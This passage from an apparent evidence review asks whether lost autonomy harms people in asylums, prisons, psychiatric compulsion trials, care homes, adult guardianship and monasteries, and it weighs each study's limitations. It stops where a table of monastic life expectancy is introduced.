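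These results are evidence against the idea that years in an asylum leave most patients unable to live outside one. They also give little support to the idea that a lack of control kept patients ill, because people who gained more say over their lives showed few clinical gains in the first year. But the move also gave patients new homes and neighbours, and most still had staff to help them. *Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) Project 33* covered 737 discharged patients, and Leff and his colleagues found that more of them became incontinent or immobile and that contact with relatives declined. They thought the benefits greatly outweighed these drawbacks, provided that the money spent on the hospitals went into community services.

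Studies elsewhere have mostly reached similar conclusions. *A study of long stay patients resettled in the community*, by Barbato, D'Avanzo and colleagues, found no clinical decline and some improvement in social behaviour among patients after a hospital near Milan closed. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services*, by Dalton-Locke and colleagues (2021), reviewed 18 studies of resettlement from several countries. Most patients remained clinically stable, and they tended to be happier with where they lived. But the evidence was generally of low quality, and only one study randomly assigned patients to stay or leave.

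The gains patients make after leaving hospital do not always last. *Better off in the community?* followed patients who looked after themselves better and functioned better socially in their first year out, but had lost these gains after five years. They still wanted to stay out of hospital. Community homes may also leave residents with little to do for themselves, and the researchers called for more staff training so that residents could achieve more.

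A hospital closure in Como, Italy, provides some evidence that unused skills are part of the problem. Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital*, compared patients who had six months of intensive rehabilitation before discharge with patients who had routine care. Assessors who did not know which care each patient had received rated the rehabilitation group as less disabled throughout the next five years. Practising skills probably helped, but the extra attention and encouragement may have helped too.

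Some people remain too ill to manage alone, however much practice they get. Trieman and Leff's *Long-term outcome of long-stay psychiatric in-patients* studied a group of TAPS patients whom staff considered too disturbed to move out. More recently, Edwards, Meaden and Commander's *A 10-year follow-up service evaluation of the treatment pathway outcomes* (2023) traced 85 patients from English rehabilitation wards for ten years. Nineteen never left hospital, and only nine were living independently at the end of the study or when they died. Their dependence could come from illness, from years of hospital life, or from having nowhere suitable to go.

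### Long prison sentences

Prisoners are a useful comparison because most do not have an illness like schizophrenia that could explain their passivity. For *Coping, Behavior, and Adaptation in Prison Inmates* (1988), Zamble and Porporino interviewed 133 men in Ontario, Canada, about their lives before and during prison. Many were severely distressed at the start of their sentences, but Zamble and Porporino found little general or lasting emotional disturbance at follow-up, although some men were still disturbed well into their sentences. Few men changed their behaviour for the better.

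Edward Zamble followed 25 long-term prisoners for more than seven years and found no sign of general deterioration (*Behavior and Adaptation in Long-Term Prison Inmates*, 1992). The men became less bored and less unhappy, spent more time working and received more visits. They socialized less with other prisoners but kept up their contacts outside. These findings contrast with the apathy that Barton described, and they suggest that people can adjust to a severe loss of control if they still have work and visitors.

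However, Zamble first measured the men at the start of their sentences, one of the worst times in a prisoner's life. They could feel much better later and still feel worse than they would at home. After several years, the men did not find life in prison any more rewarding than before, or think they had fewer problems. A sample of twenty-five is also too small to show how often prison seriously harms a minority of prisoners.

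Prisoners may cope by giving up on problems they can't solve. *Effect of time in prison on prisoners' use of coping strategies* compared men serving shorter and longer sentences in two prisons. Those with longer sentences relied more on managing their feelings and less on tackling the source of a problem. Because the researchers questioned each man only once, they could not show that prison had changed how he coped. Managing one's feelings is sensible when one can't change the situation, but the habit could cause trouble after release, when a former prisoner has to find a job and somewhere to live.

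Studies inside prison would miss harm that appears only after release. In 2013, Marieke Liem and Maarten Kunst reported on interviews with 25 released people who had served an average of 19 years of a life sentence. Some described difficulty making decisions, distrust of others and a feeling of not belonging in ordinary life. These accounts fit the idea that people lose skills they cannot use in prison, but the study had no comparison group, and some of the difficulties may have begun before prison or come from violence inside it.

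### Choice inside prison

Even the strictest prison leaves people some choices, and researchers can compare prisoners who have more of them with prisoners who have fewer. A study by the Colorado Department of Corrections (2010) compared prisoners in the general population with those in administrative segregation, who spent about 23 hours a day alone in a cell. Wellbeing improved in every group between the first and second tests and then stayed roughly stable. Prisoners with mental illnesses did not deteriorate faster in segregation, although the researchers had expected them to. Critics, including the psychologist Craig Haney, argue that the comparison was unsound because prisoners moved between segregation and ordinary housing during the study. The study is therefore weak evidence that losing nearly all remaining choice does no harm.

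Small choices can matter a lot to prisoners. In a low-security Norwegian prison that let men buy and cook their own food, the men told researchers they valued deciding what and when to eat. The study's title, *I decide for myself. I'm like the boss of myself*, quotes one of them. Food was one of the few things they could decide about, so it came to represent how much say they had in general. The men connected the new system with better physical and mental health, but choice may not be the only reason, because the system also taught them to cook and gave them more reason to spend time together.

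In a 2017 survey of Belgian prisoners, Jolene van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues found that those who thought they had more choice reported a better quality of life, apparently because they felt more autonomous. Contentment may also lead prisoners to notice more choices or get on better with the officers who grant them, and the same uncertainty about cause and effect applies to self-determination theorists' other surveys.

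Having something worthwhile to do may matter as much as having a choice. In *Including Prisoners in Research Design*, a recent study, older prisoners who helped to design a health programme all said they needed purposeful activity, and found that a suitable prison job gave them an identity and some self-respect. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, a recent review, reports that psychiatric inpatients are about equally bored whatever their diagnosis. It attributes their boredom mainly to the ward, including its monotony and patients' lack of say. The similarity between diagnoses does not show how much of the boredom comes from the lack of say, because a busy ward where staff still decided everything might relieve much of the monotony.

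Comparing whole prisons is difficult because those that let people decide more are often smaller and safer, and take prisoners whom officials already trust. More choice can also come with closer supervision. A prisoner may be free to plan his own day but know that staff will use his plan as evidence of whether he is fit for release. Criminologists call this kind of pressure "tightness", and it can affect everything a prisoner does. He may have more choices than an inmate of an old-fashioned prison but no more autonomy, as self-determination theory defines it.

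## Separating lost autonomy from neglect, stigma and poor care

People who enter an asylum, a prison or a nursing home often lose company, activity, status and decent care along with their choices, and many were ill before they arrived. The apathy that Barton described could have come from any of these.

To isolate one cause, a researcher needs two groups that differ in that respect and no other.

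| Possible cause | Example | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost choice | Staff decide when a resident eats, sleeps and goes out | Same building, company, activities and care, but only one group makes these decisions |
| Lost company | Friends stop visiting | Same rules and care, with and without regular visitors |
| Idleness | Nothing happens between meals | Same rules and care, with and without a full day of activities that staff choose |
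| Lost status | Employers avoid a former patient | Same treatment, but outsiders know about it in only one group |
| Poor care | Staff ignore a resident's pain | Same rules, with good care and with bad |
| Earlier illness | Schizophrenia makes a patient withdrawn wherever he lives | Equally ill people, with chance deciding who enters the institution |

No study of institutional life matches the first row exactly. Several come close enough to rule out some of the other explanations.

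### Idle patients and neglected children

John Wing and George Brown compared long-stay patients with schizophrenia in three English hospitals in the 1960s. They called the harm that hospital life added to the illness "institutionalism". According to *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization*, they thought its severity depended on the social pressures of the institution, how long the patient had lived under them, and how vulnerable the patient had been on arrival.

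Patients in the hospitals with richer social surroundings behaved and spoke more normally, and had fewer "negative" symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of motivation. *Inpatient care 50 years after the process of deinstitutionalisation* reports that between 1960 and 1964 social conditions improved in all three hospitals, and so did the patients. It adds that the best predictor of a patient's improvement was a fall in the time spent doing nothing.

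These patients improved while still in hospital and under its doctors' authority, so some of their apathy must have had a cause other than confinement itself. But Wing and Brown did not assign patients to busier wards at random, and patients find more to do as their illness improves. Livelier wards may also have given patients more control. The findings don't show whether a timetable imposed by nurses would have worked as well as activities patients chose themselves. They also concern symptoms and behaviour, and a patient may talk more without being any happier.

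The Bucharest Early Intervention Project addressed the problem of selection by assigning children to foster or institutional care at random. From 2001, researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest, Romania. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to choose which half would go to foster families that the project had found and trained. The other half stayed in institutional care. A further 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

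*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that at 16, children randomly assigned to foster care were less irritable than those in the institutional group. By then the groups had become less distinct, because the researchers allowed children to be moved out of institutions and some foster placements broke down. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, many children in the institutional group were living with some kind of family. The measured difference therefore probably understates the benefit of leaving an institution early and permanently. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* rated six reports from the project and found some concerns about bias in all of them.

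The trial is strong evidence that neglect harms small children, but it provides little evidence about autonomy. A two-year-old in a loving foster family doesn't decide where to live, what to eat or when to go to bed. She gains affection, stimulation and an adult who stays. She may also gain control in the contingency sense. If staff feed and change infants by the clock, crying doesn't affect when an adult comes (ΔP is zero), whereas a foster mother usually comes when the child cries. The trial can't separate the effects of that control from those of the affection that comes with it, and it provides even less evidence about adults who once ran their own lives.

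### More compulsion with the same care

A trial of adult psychiatric patients in England came much closer to varying autonomy alone. Since 2008, psychiatrists in England and Wales have been able to discharge a detained patient on a community treatment order. The patient lives at home but has to meet conditions, such as taking medication or living at a particular address. Staff can't medicate patients by force at home, but the psychiatrist can recall them to hospital for up to 72 hours.

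Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, randomly assigned 336 patients to a community treatment order or to "Section 17 leave", an older arrangement in which a detained patient goes home for a short trial period. Patients on leave normally became voluntary patients soon afterwards. The median first spell of compulsion outside hospital lasted 183 days on an order and 8 days on leave. Over the whole year, the median patient spent 255 days under compulsion in the order group and 102 in the leave group.

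Both groups had the same kinds of illness and saw clinical staff about equally often. All of them had been detained in hospital, so any stigma from that was similar. The main difference was how long someone else had legal power over them.

The orders didn't keep patients out of hospital, though Burns and colleagues had expected them to. Hospitals readmitted 59 of the 166 patients on orders and 60 of the 167 on leave, or 36 per cent of each group. The two groups' symptoms and social functioning were also almost identical after a year.

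In *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders (CTOs)*, Simon, Mayer and colleagues (2020) looked at how the same patients rated their own lives. One questionnaire scored "capability", meaning what people are able to do and be, from 0 to 100. A loss of freedom would most likely appear in this score. After a year the average was 70 for patients on orders and 68 for patients on leave, but the groups had also differed by about two points at the start. Changes in health-related quality of life did not differ between the groups either. Simon and colleagues also cite a four-year follow-up that found no link between time on an order and quality of life or capability.

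So months of additional compulsion had no detectable effect on wellbeing. This is evidence against the view that any loss of autonomy does serious harm, but it is weaker than it looks because more than half of the patients gave no usable answers about their health-related quality of life at 12 months. Simon and colleagues had to fill the gaps with statistical estimates. The patients who had stopped answering may have been the ones who most resented the order.

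The two groups' treatment also overlapped. Burns and Molodynski acknowledge in *Community treatment orders* (2014) that more than a fifth of patients did not receive the treatment they were randomly assigned. Psychiatrists never imposed an order on 35 patients assigned to one, moved 40 patients straight from leave to an order, and never discharged another 13. Even patients on an order lived at home, where they could choose their meals, friends and bedtimes. OCTET therefore compared two degrees of supervision rather than freedom with life in an asylum.

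The psychiatrist David Curtis raised the opposite objection to the trial. Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argues that psychiatrists who believed in the orders would have kept their neediest patients out of it. He doubts that a patient who could safely become voluntary after eight days of leave needed an order at all. Burns and Molodynski had asked teams to put forward every patient they were considering for an order, and they found that those who took part resembled patients on orders elsewhere. They concede that they don't know how many eligible patients they missed. Selection could also have hidden harm, because patients who hated the idea of an order had good reason to refuse to take part. Everyone in the trial had agreed to let chance decide how long they stayed under compulsion, and 91 of the 442 patients whom the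 researchers approached refused.

### Why readmission is the wrong measure of autonomy

Burns and colleagues chose readmission as their main outcome because governments had introduced the orders to prevent it. Readmission is a sensible test of whether compulsion works as treatment, but a poor test of whether it makes people's lives worse. One patient could stay out of hospital for a year but dread every compulsory appointment, while another could be readmitted for a fortnight and be content for the rest of the year.

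Readmission also depends on what staff do. A psychiatrist who can easily recall a patient may spot a relapse early and avoid a long admission, or may bring the patient in over something that a voluntary patient would have got through at home. If both happen, the effects could cancel out. *The epistemic challenges of CTOs* describes admission rates as an increasingly disputed measure of whether the orders work.

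The result is also imprecise, even though the two percentages match. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between them runs from 0.75 to 1.33, so the orders might have cut readmissions by as much as a quarter or raised them by as much as a third.

Burns and Molodynski treat the result as a reason to respect patients' liberty. Compulsion takes freedom from patients and, as far as they can tell, gives them nothing in return, so they called for psychiatrists to stop imposing new orders outside research. Their argument doesn't depend on lost freedom lowering anyone's mood. Someone could accept it because they think freedom matters for its own sake, a view that readmission rates can't confirm or refute.

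### Unlocking the ward

Indregard, Tesli and colleagues (2024) directly asked patients in Oslo how coerced they felt. *A pragmatic randomised controlled non-inferiority trial of open-door policy* compared two open-door acute psychiatric wards with three that carried on as usual. An ethics committee let the researchers include patients without asking for consent, so unlike Burns and colleagues, they did not lose the people most likely to object. They randomized 556 patients, about three-quarters of whom had a psychotic disorder and had come to hospital against their will.

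This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that open doors were not much worse than usual care. The researchers compared the proportion of hospital stays in which staff used a coercive measure, such as restraint, isolation or involuntary medication, and decided in advance to tolerate a difference of up to 15 per cent. The result fell within that margin. *Open-door policy versus treatment-as-usual in urban psychiatric inpatient wards* (Rustad Indregard, Nussle and colleagues, 2024) also reports 0.15 incidents of violence against staff per stay on the open wards and 0.18 on the usual-care wards. No patient in either group killed themselves during the trial.

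Patients on the open wards also reported less coercion and rated the atmosphere more highly, but the wards differed in more than whether the door was open. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, the open wards had peer workers on the staff and planned treatment in open discussion with relatives or outside services. Patients might have liked the open wards because someone listened to them, rather than because the door was open.

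The Oslo trial also has smaller problems. Patients knew which kind of ward they were on, and the admissions team worked from an open list, so staff could have seen where the next patient would go. Rating a ward's atmosphere is also quite different from rating one's life. Even so, the trial, unlike OCTET, supports the modest conclusion that acutely ill people notice when a ward gives them more freedom and respect, and prefer it.

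### Care homes during the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 many governments closed care homes to visitors to protect residents from COVID-19. Residents kept the same rooms and the same illnesses, and they had done nothing to cause the restrictions, which makes the lockdowns a useful natural experiment on restricting people for their own good. But several things changed at once. *From wave to wave*, a Dutch study, describes homes that barred relatives, kept residents inside, and often turned away physiotherapists, psychologists and hairdressers too. The virus was also killing residents, and staff were under great strain.

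Residents interviewed during the pandemic for *Exploring experiences of loneliness among Canadian long‐term care residents* described missing their families and grieving, and the researchers thought that confining people to their rooms might sometimes do more harm than the infection would have. Gerritsen, Backhaus and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Visitation Guidelines During COVID-19 on Well-Being and Daily Life*, surveyed 76 Dutch nursing homes three times and concluded that the ban on visitors had reduced residents' wellbeing. But their first survey was in May 2020, when the ban was already in force, so they had no survey of their own from before the ban.

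Studies that followed residents from before the lockdowns give less clear results. *The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents*, a rapid review, found 14 papers on depression and anxiety, of which only five tracked people over time. In two of these, depression and anxiety stayed about the same through the first lockdown. *Surviving Through Solitude* used national data on Swedes who lived in nursing homes in both 2019 and 2020. These residents were more likely to feel lonely in 2020, but a decline in their health accounted for the increase, and the researchers detected no additional effect of the national ban on visits.

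The Swedish result is surprising, but it doesn't show that residents didn't mind. Many were already anxious before the pandemic, and people who hardly ever had visitors lost little when the visits stopped. The study also covers only the early months. Loneliness is mainly a measure of lost company, so a resident who was furious that nobody had asked her opinion could have answered the question about loneliness just as she had a year earlier.

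### Moving into a nursing home

Nursing-home residents tend to be lonelier and less satisfied than people of the same age who live at home, but they are also frailer, which could explain the difference. The Dutch study *Well-being right before and after a permanent nursing home admission* (Bom, Bakx and Rellstab, 2021) therefore compared residents with people who were about to move in. It used surveys of 2,255 people aged 75 or over, some of whom answered up to a year before admission and others up to 18 months after. The researchers weighted the two groups to be similar in health, income and need for care just before admission.

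People who had moved into a home in the past six months were lonelier than people who were about to, by 1.1 points on a scale that runs to 11. They were also at greater risk of anxiety and depression, and felt less in control of their lives. Bom and colleagues note that the drop in perceived control was slightly larger than the drop that typically follows a bad event in old age, such as a relative's financial crisis. Among people who had lived in a home for more than six months, loneliness and mood were back to about the level before admission. Perceived control had stopped falling but, in the simple averages, had not recovered.

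If that pattern is right, residents' mood can recover even when their sense of control stays low. The evidence is thin, because only 291 respondents had been in a home for more than six months and only one of the two surveys included the question about control. The researchers also left out anyone who stayed less than a year, and about 30 per cent of new residents die within that time.

On average, the people about to move in already felt that they had too little control, and their sense of control was falling. A woman who can't get down her own stairs has lost a good deal of control before she enters any institution. Moving may replace one kind of powerlessness with another, while also giving her company and hot meals.

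Following the same people over time gives an even more favourable picture. *Do Europeans really feel better at home than in a nursing home?* (Laferrère and Schoenmaeckers, 2026) first reports that residents' life satisfaction was about 8 per cent lower than that of people living at home. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for health, disability and money. Residents' life satisfaction was again lower when they were matched with similar people living at home. But when people were compared with themselves before and after the move, their life satisfaction was higher in the nursing home. *Life satisfaction can rise after moving into a nursing home* (2025), a summary from SHARE, the survey that supplied the data, adds that women, single people and people without children gained most. They may have had the least help at home.

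People often move into a care home after a fall or a bereavement, when they are at their lowest, and some would have felt better later wherever they lived. Those who do worst in the home may also die or become too ill to answer the next survey. Both effects would make the move look better than it was.

Bakx, Wouterse and colleagues (2020), in *Better off at home?*, studied nursing-home admission in the Netherlands, where approval is partly a matter of chance. Anyone who wants a publicly funded place needs an assessor's approval, and an office planner assigns applications to assessors without considering the applicant's health. Some assessors approved 53 per cent of their cases and others 99 per cent, so the decision for borderline applicants depended partly on who assessed them. Among 51,047 applicants, approval made a move within six months about 20 percentage points more likely. It had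 no significant effect on deaths, and it cut the chance of a hospital stay in the following year by 9 percentage points.

This is the best evidence available on whether nursing homes shorten borderline applicants' lives. It shows no sign that they do, although an effect of a few percentage points could have gone undetected. About half of the applicants who were refused moved in later. Bakx and colleagues had no data on how anyone felt, so their results can't show whether residents who lived just as long were unhappy there.

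### How much of the harm comes from lost autonomy

There may be no single percentage of the harm that is due to lost autonomy. Suppose that residents rate their lives at 8 out of 10 if they have both choice and good care, 7 with good care but no choice, 6 with choice but poor care, and 3 with neither. Losing both lowers their rating by 5 points. Losing choice lowers it by 1 point if the care is good and 3 points if it is poor, so lost choice could account for a fifth of the harm or three-fifths, depending on which loss one counts first.

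For people who are well cared for, the relevant drop is the one from 8 to 7. The studies of adults suggest it is fairly small on the outcomes they measured. Psychiatric patients did about as well with more compulsion as with less, and new nursing-home residents mostly recovered their mood within months. Idleness, neglect and earlier illness probably explain more of the apathy Barton saw on the wards than lost choice does. This judgement is about partial losses, though. The patients in OCTET lived at home, and many of the Dutch residents had chosen to apply. None of these studies included people in good health and good company who went from running their own lives to deciding nothing, with no prospect of regaining control.

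Lost choice also does some of its harm through neglect, stigma and poor care. A hotel guest with a filthy room can complain, refuse to pay or leave, but a patient on a locked ward has to live with it unless somebody notices. Adjusting for poor care can therefore hide some of the harm that lost choice does, as adjusting for illness can in the survival studies.

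## Adult guardianship and supported decision-making

Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the authority to make some or all of an adult's decisions in order to protect her. Many people under guardianship otherwise live fairly ordinary lives, and may have a job, a home and good care. Guardianship is therefore a useful test of whether losing the legal power to decide does harm without the other deprivations of an institution. *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (National Disability Authority, 2026) includes an interview with a woman it calls Patricia, who had been under wardship, Ireland's version of guardianship. She had her own flat, paid her own rent and did her own shopping, but said she "didn't have freedom".

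### How a court appoints a guardian

Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making*, describe the American guardianship procedure, which varies between states. Someone, often a parent, files a petition alleging that a person cannot make some or all of her own decisions. The court examines the evidence about her capacity, which usually includes a professional's assessment. The judge can refuse the petition, or grant a full or limited order. A limited order might cover only an inheritance, while a full order removes all of the person's legal power to make decisions.

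A full guardian can decide where someone lives, what medical treatment she has and how she spends her money. According to National Core Indicators' *What Do NCI Data Tell Us About People With IDD* (2021), she may also need the guardian's approval to sign a lease or get a driving licence. The National Council on Disability's *New federal research examines guardianships of people with intellectual, developmental disabilities* (2019) notes that she can also lose the right to marry. A full order can therefore take away decisions that a person is able to make, such as whom to marry, along with those she is not, such as how to manage a large inheritance.

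Judges are supposed to prefer limited orders where these would be enough, but Kohn and colleagues conclude that reforms encouraging limited orders have had remarkably little effect. In Minnesota, a court may appoint a guardian only if the person lacks capacity and no less restrictive arrangement would meet their needs. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025) cites a survey of the state's judicial officers in which only 77 per cent said they always confirmed that the person lacked capacity, and only 64 per cent said they always confirmed that less restrictive options would not work. *Guardianship* (Hamre and Nord, 2023) cites an Indiana report in which only 2 per cent of people facing guardianship had a lawyer at the hearing.

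The National Core Indicators survey programme collects data on American adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who use public services. Its *National Report 2024-25* (2026) covers the guardianship status of 30,720 people. About 28 per cent had a full guardian, 10 per cent had a limited one, and 11 per cent had a guardian whose powers were unclear. The proportion without a guardian ranged from 10 per cent in Connecticut to 82 per cent in Maryland. People's disabilities are unlikely to differ that much between the two states, so whether someone keeps legal capacity probably depends a good deal on local law and custom.

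### The right to support

Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Governments must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it, with safeguards against abuse and undue influence. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must both offer this support and abolish systems in which others decide for disabled people. Few have abolished them, and Kohn and colleagues note that even the countries usually seen as models keep guardianship as a fallback.

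In supported decision-making, an adult gets help with decisions but keeps the authority to make them. Suppose Daniel, who has an intellectual disability, wants to rent a flat. His sister goes through the lease with him, helps him work out what he would have left after paying the rent, and warns him that the flat is a long way from his job. If he still wants it, he signs the lease, whereas a guardian could have refused. They might write an agreement listing the decisions she helps with, and Daniel can end the arrangement whenever he likes.

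Ireland's new system has several levels of support. An assistant explains information and options, while a co-decision-maker makes decisions jointly with the person. A decision-making representative decides on the person's behalf and so has much of a guardian's power, but unlike a guardian must follow the person's wishes as far as practicable rather than other people's view of her best interests.

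### Comparing people with and without guardians

National Core Indicators' 2018–19 survey shows how many people chose various things for themselves:

| Decision | With a guardian | Without a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Where to live | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Whom to live with | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Daily schedule | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| What to buy with spending money | 86.7% | 94.1% |

The gap is about 22 percentage points for the two housing decisions and less than 10 for the everyday ones. Guardianship seems to be associated with a loss of control over major decisions, which studies of nursing homes have largely neglected. But the comparison does not adjust for disability. People with more severe disabilities are probably more likely to have guardians and may also find it harder to choose a home. The figures also measure choice rather than wellbeing.

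Nye-Lengerman and Narby (2017), using the same survey programme, found that people with guardians are less likely to have paid work. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* describes an analysis by Nord and colleagues in which people with guardians were less likely to have a job as a goal in their service plan (odds ratio 0.75). Without that goal, they would get no help to find work. Guardians may be holding people back, or they may be looking after people for whom work is a less realistic aim.

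Hamre and Nord report that people under guardianship have a lower quality of life and feel more helpless and hopeless. National Core Indicators' 2021 summary makes a similar claim. Both rely on earlier reports, and neither describes a comparison of equally disabled people with and without guardians that would show guardianship is the cause. Kohn and colleagues cite interviews with 13 people who had public guardians. Many of the 13 felt powerless, but they may have felt that way before the guardianship order.

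Teaster and Shealy (2023), in *Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas*, examined every new adult guardianship in one rural Virginia jurisdiction over three years. No guardian reported any improvement in the person's mental or physical health. This is weak evidence that guardianship fails to help, because the most common conditions were dementia and intellectual disability, which it could hardly cure.

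*The Relationship Between Personal Wellbeing, Choice and NDIS Individualised Planning and Support*, an Australian study, measured wellbeing on a scale designed for people with intellectual disabilities. Scores were higher among people who had support to help decide the rules of their home, and among those who had a key to it. These freedoms are more substantial than choosing a meal, but they are not the same as legal capacity. A person under guardianship can have a front-door key, and staff may set the rules in the home of someone who has no guardian.

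### Leaving wardship in Ireland

Ireland's system, called wardship, rested on an 1871 law under which courts declared people "of unsound mind". The High Court took responsibility for a ward's decisions, and a person known as a committee, usually a relative, handled daily affairs. A new law came into force in April 2023 and gave the court three years to review and discharge all 2,173 adult wards. By the end of November 2025 the court had discharged only 250 and appointed representatives for 195 of them.

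The National Disability Authority's researchers selected 27 people in or recently out of wardship, aiming for a range of experiences rather than a representative sample. Eleven could not take part even with help, so the researchers interviewed their committees instead. Seven of the other 16 had their committee with them during the interview, which may have made them less willing to criticize. The researchers also interviewed professionals and watched 66 court hearings, but they did not score anyone's wellbeing.

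Most of the wards who spoke for themselves described wardship as restrictive and disempowering. They resented having to ask permission to go on holiday, have a medical procedure or spend their own money. Patricia was angry that the court gave her no chance to make mistakes and learn from them, as other people her age did. Some felt ashamed, and one man, given the pseudonym Morgan, said wardship made him feel like a criminal.

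A few wards, however, said wardship barely affected their daily lives, and one woman had an operation and went on holiday without telling the court. Another former ward was glad that officials had stopped him spending a large sum too quickly. In self-determination theory's terms, he had come to endorse the restriction, while Patricia experienced hers as pressure.

Only five of the 27 had left wardship. They described freedom and relief, but also fear. Morgan said his head was spinning with the responsibility, though he later settled into independent life with a job and was proud of managing it. Four of the five had left without any formal support, meaning the court had just found them capable of making their own decisions. Their relief is evidence that wardship weighed on people who probably did not need it, but little can be inferred from it about the much larger group who now have representatives.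 The researchers planned second interviews at least six months after discharge, but managed only two.

### Minnesota and the pilot projects

In 2024 Minnesota gave grants to five organizations to promote supported decision-making. Some worked with people already under guardianship and others with people at risk of it, including teenagers with disabilities and hospital patients. Over 15 months the organizations provided direct services to 567 people and helped 71 to set up a less restrictive arrangement, regain some rights or end a guardianship.

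These 71 cases show that some people can manage with less than full guardianship, at least in the opinion of the courts and professionals involved. The evaluation had no comparison group, so some of them might have kept or regained their rights anyway. The Minnesota Department of Human Services also states that the evaluation did not report on wellbeing or satisfaction, and that its design could not establish the programme's impact.

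Pilot projects elsewhere provide more evidence about how people felt. According to the department's review of them, many participants became more confident and felt more in control of their lives, and several projects helped people end their guardianships, but the evaluations varied widely in rigour. National Core Indicators reports that participants in a Virginia pilot became more independent and had a better quality of life. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or compare them with similar people who kept their guardians. As in the care-home trials, extra attention from staff could also account for some of the benefit.

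### The case for a guardian

Guardianship is easiest to defend when a person cannot use support. A widow with dementia may send money every week to a man who phones her pretending to be a friend. Her son explains the fraud and she agrees to stop, but by the next call she has forgotten. Respecting her wish to send the money would leave her poorer and, before long, with fewer choices. A man with a brain injury may stop eating and refuse help because he believes nothing is wrong with him. If two sisters give a hospital opposite instructions about their mother, a court can give one of them authority or appoint someone neutral, and make that person account for what they do.

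Supported decision-making can also hide control by the supporter. Kohn and colleagues worry that a supporter may steer someone, even unintentionally, by how he frames the options, and that banks or doctors may treat the supporter's opinion as the decision. Some people will defer to their supporter. All this can happen in private, whereas a guardian at least answers to a court.

Many professionals and relatives involved in guardianship value it. In *Between the convention and conventional practice*, the overwhelming majority of the Israeli social workers interviewed thought guardianship extremely valuable for people with intellectual disabilities. Irish committees were relieved that the court looked after large sums of money, and some said its authority had helped them get wheelchairs, home help and respite care from the health service, so a ward with no legal power could end up with more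 of what she needed. But these are the opinions of people who make or recommend decisions for others, and relatives may value guardianship partly because it makes their own lives easier.

Advocates of supported decision-making reply that narrower measures can provide much of the same protection. A bank can limit withdrawals, and a person can sign a power of attorney while she can still choose who will act for her. In British Columbia, someone who appoints a representative can also appoint a monitor to oversee him. Guardianship doesn't guarantee safety either. Kohn and colleagues cite a 2010 federal investigation that identified hundreds of allegations that older people under guardianship had been abused. And someone who practises making decisions may get better at protecting herself.

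The reply is persuasive for someone like Daniel, who can understand a lease with help, but much less so for the widow, who can't remember the warning. It also depends on the person having somebody to trust. At the Irish hearings, five people who could have managed with a co-decision-maker got a representative instead, because nobody suitable was available.

Neither side can show whether guardianship or supported decision-making keeps people safer. Kohn and colleagues found almost no evidence on how people and their supporters reach decisions, and none on whether those decisions are good or how often supporters abuse their position. Thirteen years later, the National Disability Authority still reports very little evidence on the effects of supported decision-making, and similar gaps for guardianship.

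### Whether losing legal capacity lowers wellbeing

These studies cannot show that losing legal capacity itself lowers wellbeing. The American surveys compare people who differ in disability, the Irish interviews have no measurements from before wardship, and the Minnesota evaluation did not report on wellbeing. None assigned legal restrictions at random, as the English trial of community treatment orders did. The interviews are still strong evidence that legal status sometimes matters, because people traced their anger and shame to particular things, such as having to ask a court for their own money. It is not known how common or lasting such feelings are.

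Ireland could provide a better test because the law requires the court to review every ward, including those who never applied to leave. Researchers could measure wellbeing before and after discharge, and compare people whose cases were reviewed early with people still waiting. They would have to allow for other changes, such as losing the court's help with obtaining services. If most wards continue to get representatives, the study would mainly compare two arrangements in which someone else makes the decisions.

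## Constraint that people choose: monasteries, armed forces and communes

Patricia, who had her own flat, resented having to ask an Irish court for permission to go on holiday. A Benedictine monk has to ask his abbot, owns nothing, and follows a timetable that fixes when he sleeps, works, studies and prays. Goffman classed both monasteries and prisons as total institutions, yet monks and nuns seem to do well on the whole. Either strict rules do less harm than the studies of asylums suggested, or choosing such a life somehow protects people from that harm.

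### What a monk gives up and what he keeps

Catholic monks and nuns take vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. They depend on the community for everything from shoes to medicine, and they cannot marry or have children. A superior decides what work they do and often where they live, so a monk who hoped to teach may work in the kitchen for thirty years instead.

Monks take their vows in stages. *Religious, Canon Law of* describes a preparatory stage followed by a novitiate of at least a year, in which the novice lives in the community and can leave at any time. He then takes temporary vows, usually for three to six years, before taking perpetual ones. In IntraText's *Code of Canon Law*, temporary vows are invalid if the person is under 18 or makes them because of force, fear or deceit. A monk who commits himself for life has therefore already lived under the rules for about four years or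 more, and knows more about what he is entering than most soldiers or any prisoner.

Monks also keep some power over who governs them. Members or their delegates elect the head of an order, and many monasteries elect their own abbot. The Vatican's text of canon law requires superiors to have spent a suitable time in perpetual vows before taking office, so they have had to obey a superior themselves.

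Leaving a monastery gets harder with time. Someone in temporary vows can leave when the vows expire. After perpetual vows, a monk needs permission to leave, which canon law reserves for grave reasons, and he has no right to payment for his years of work. A monk of 60 can still leave, but he may have no savings and nowhere to live.

### How long monks and nuns live

The German demographer Marc Luy began studying religious orders to find out why women outlive men. Monks and nuns have similar food, housing, routines and medical care, so any remaining difference in their lifespans is more likely to be biological. *Causes of Male Excess Mortality* (Luy, 2003) compared more than 11,000 members of Bavarian communities with the German population between 1890 and 1995. The comparison also provides evidence on whether living under obedience shortens people's lives.

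Life tables for these communities give the number of further years that a 25-year-old could expect to live:

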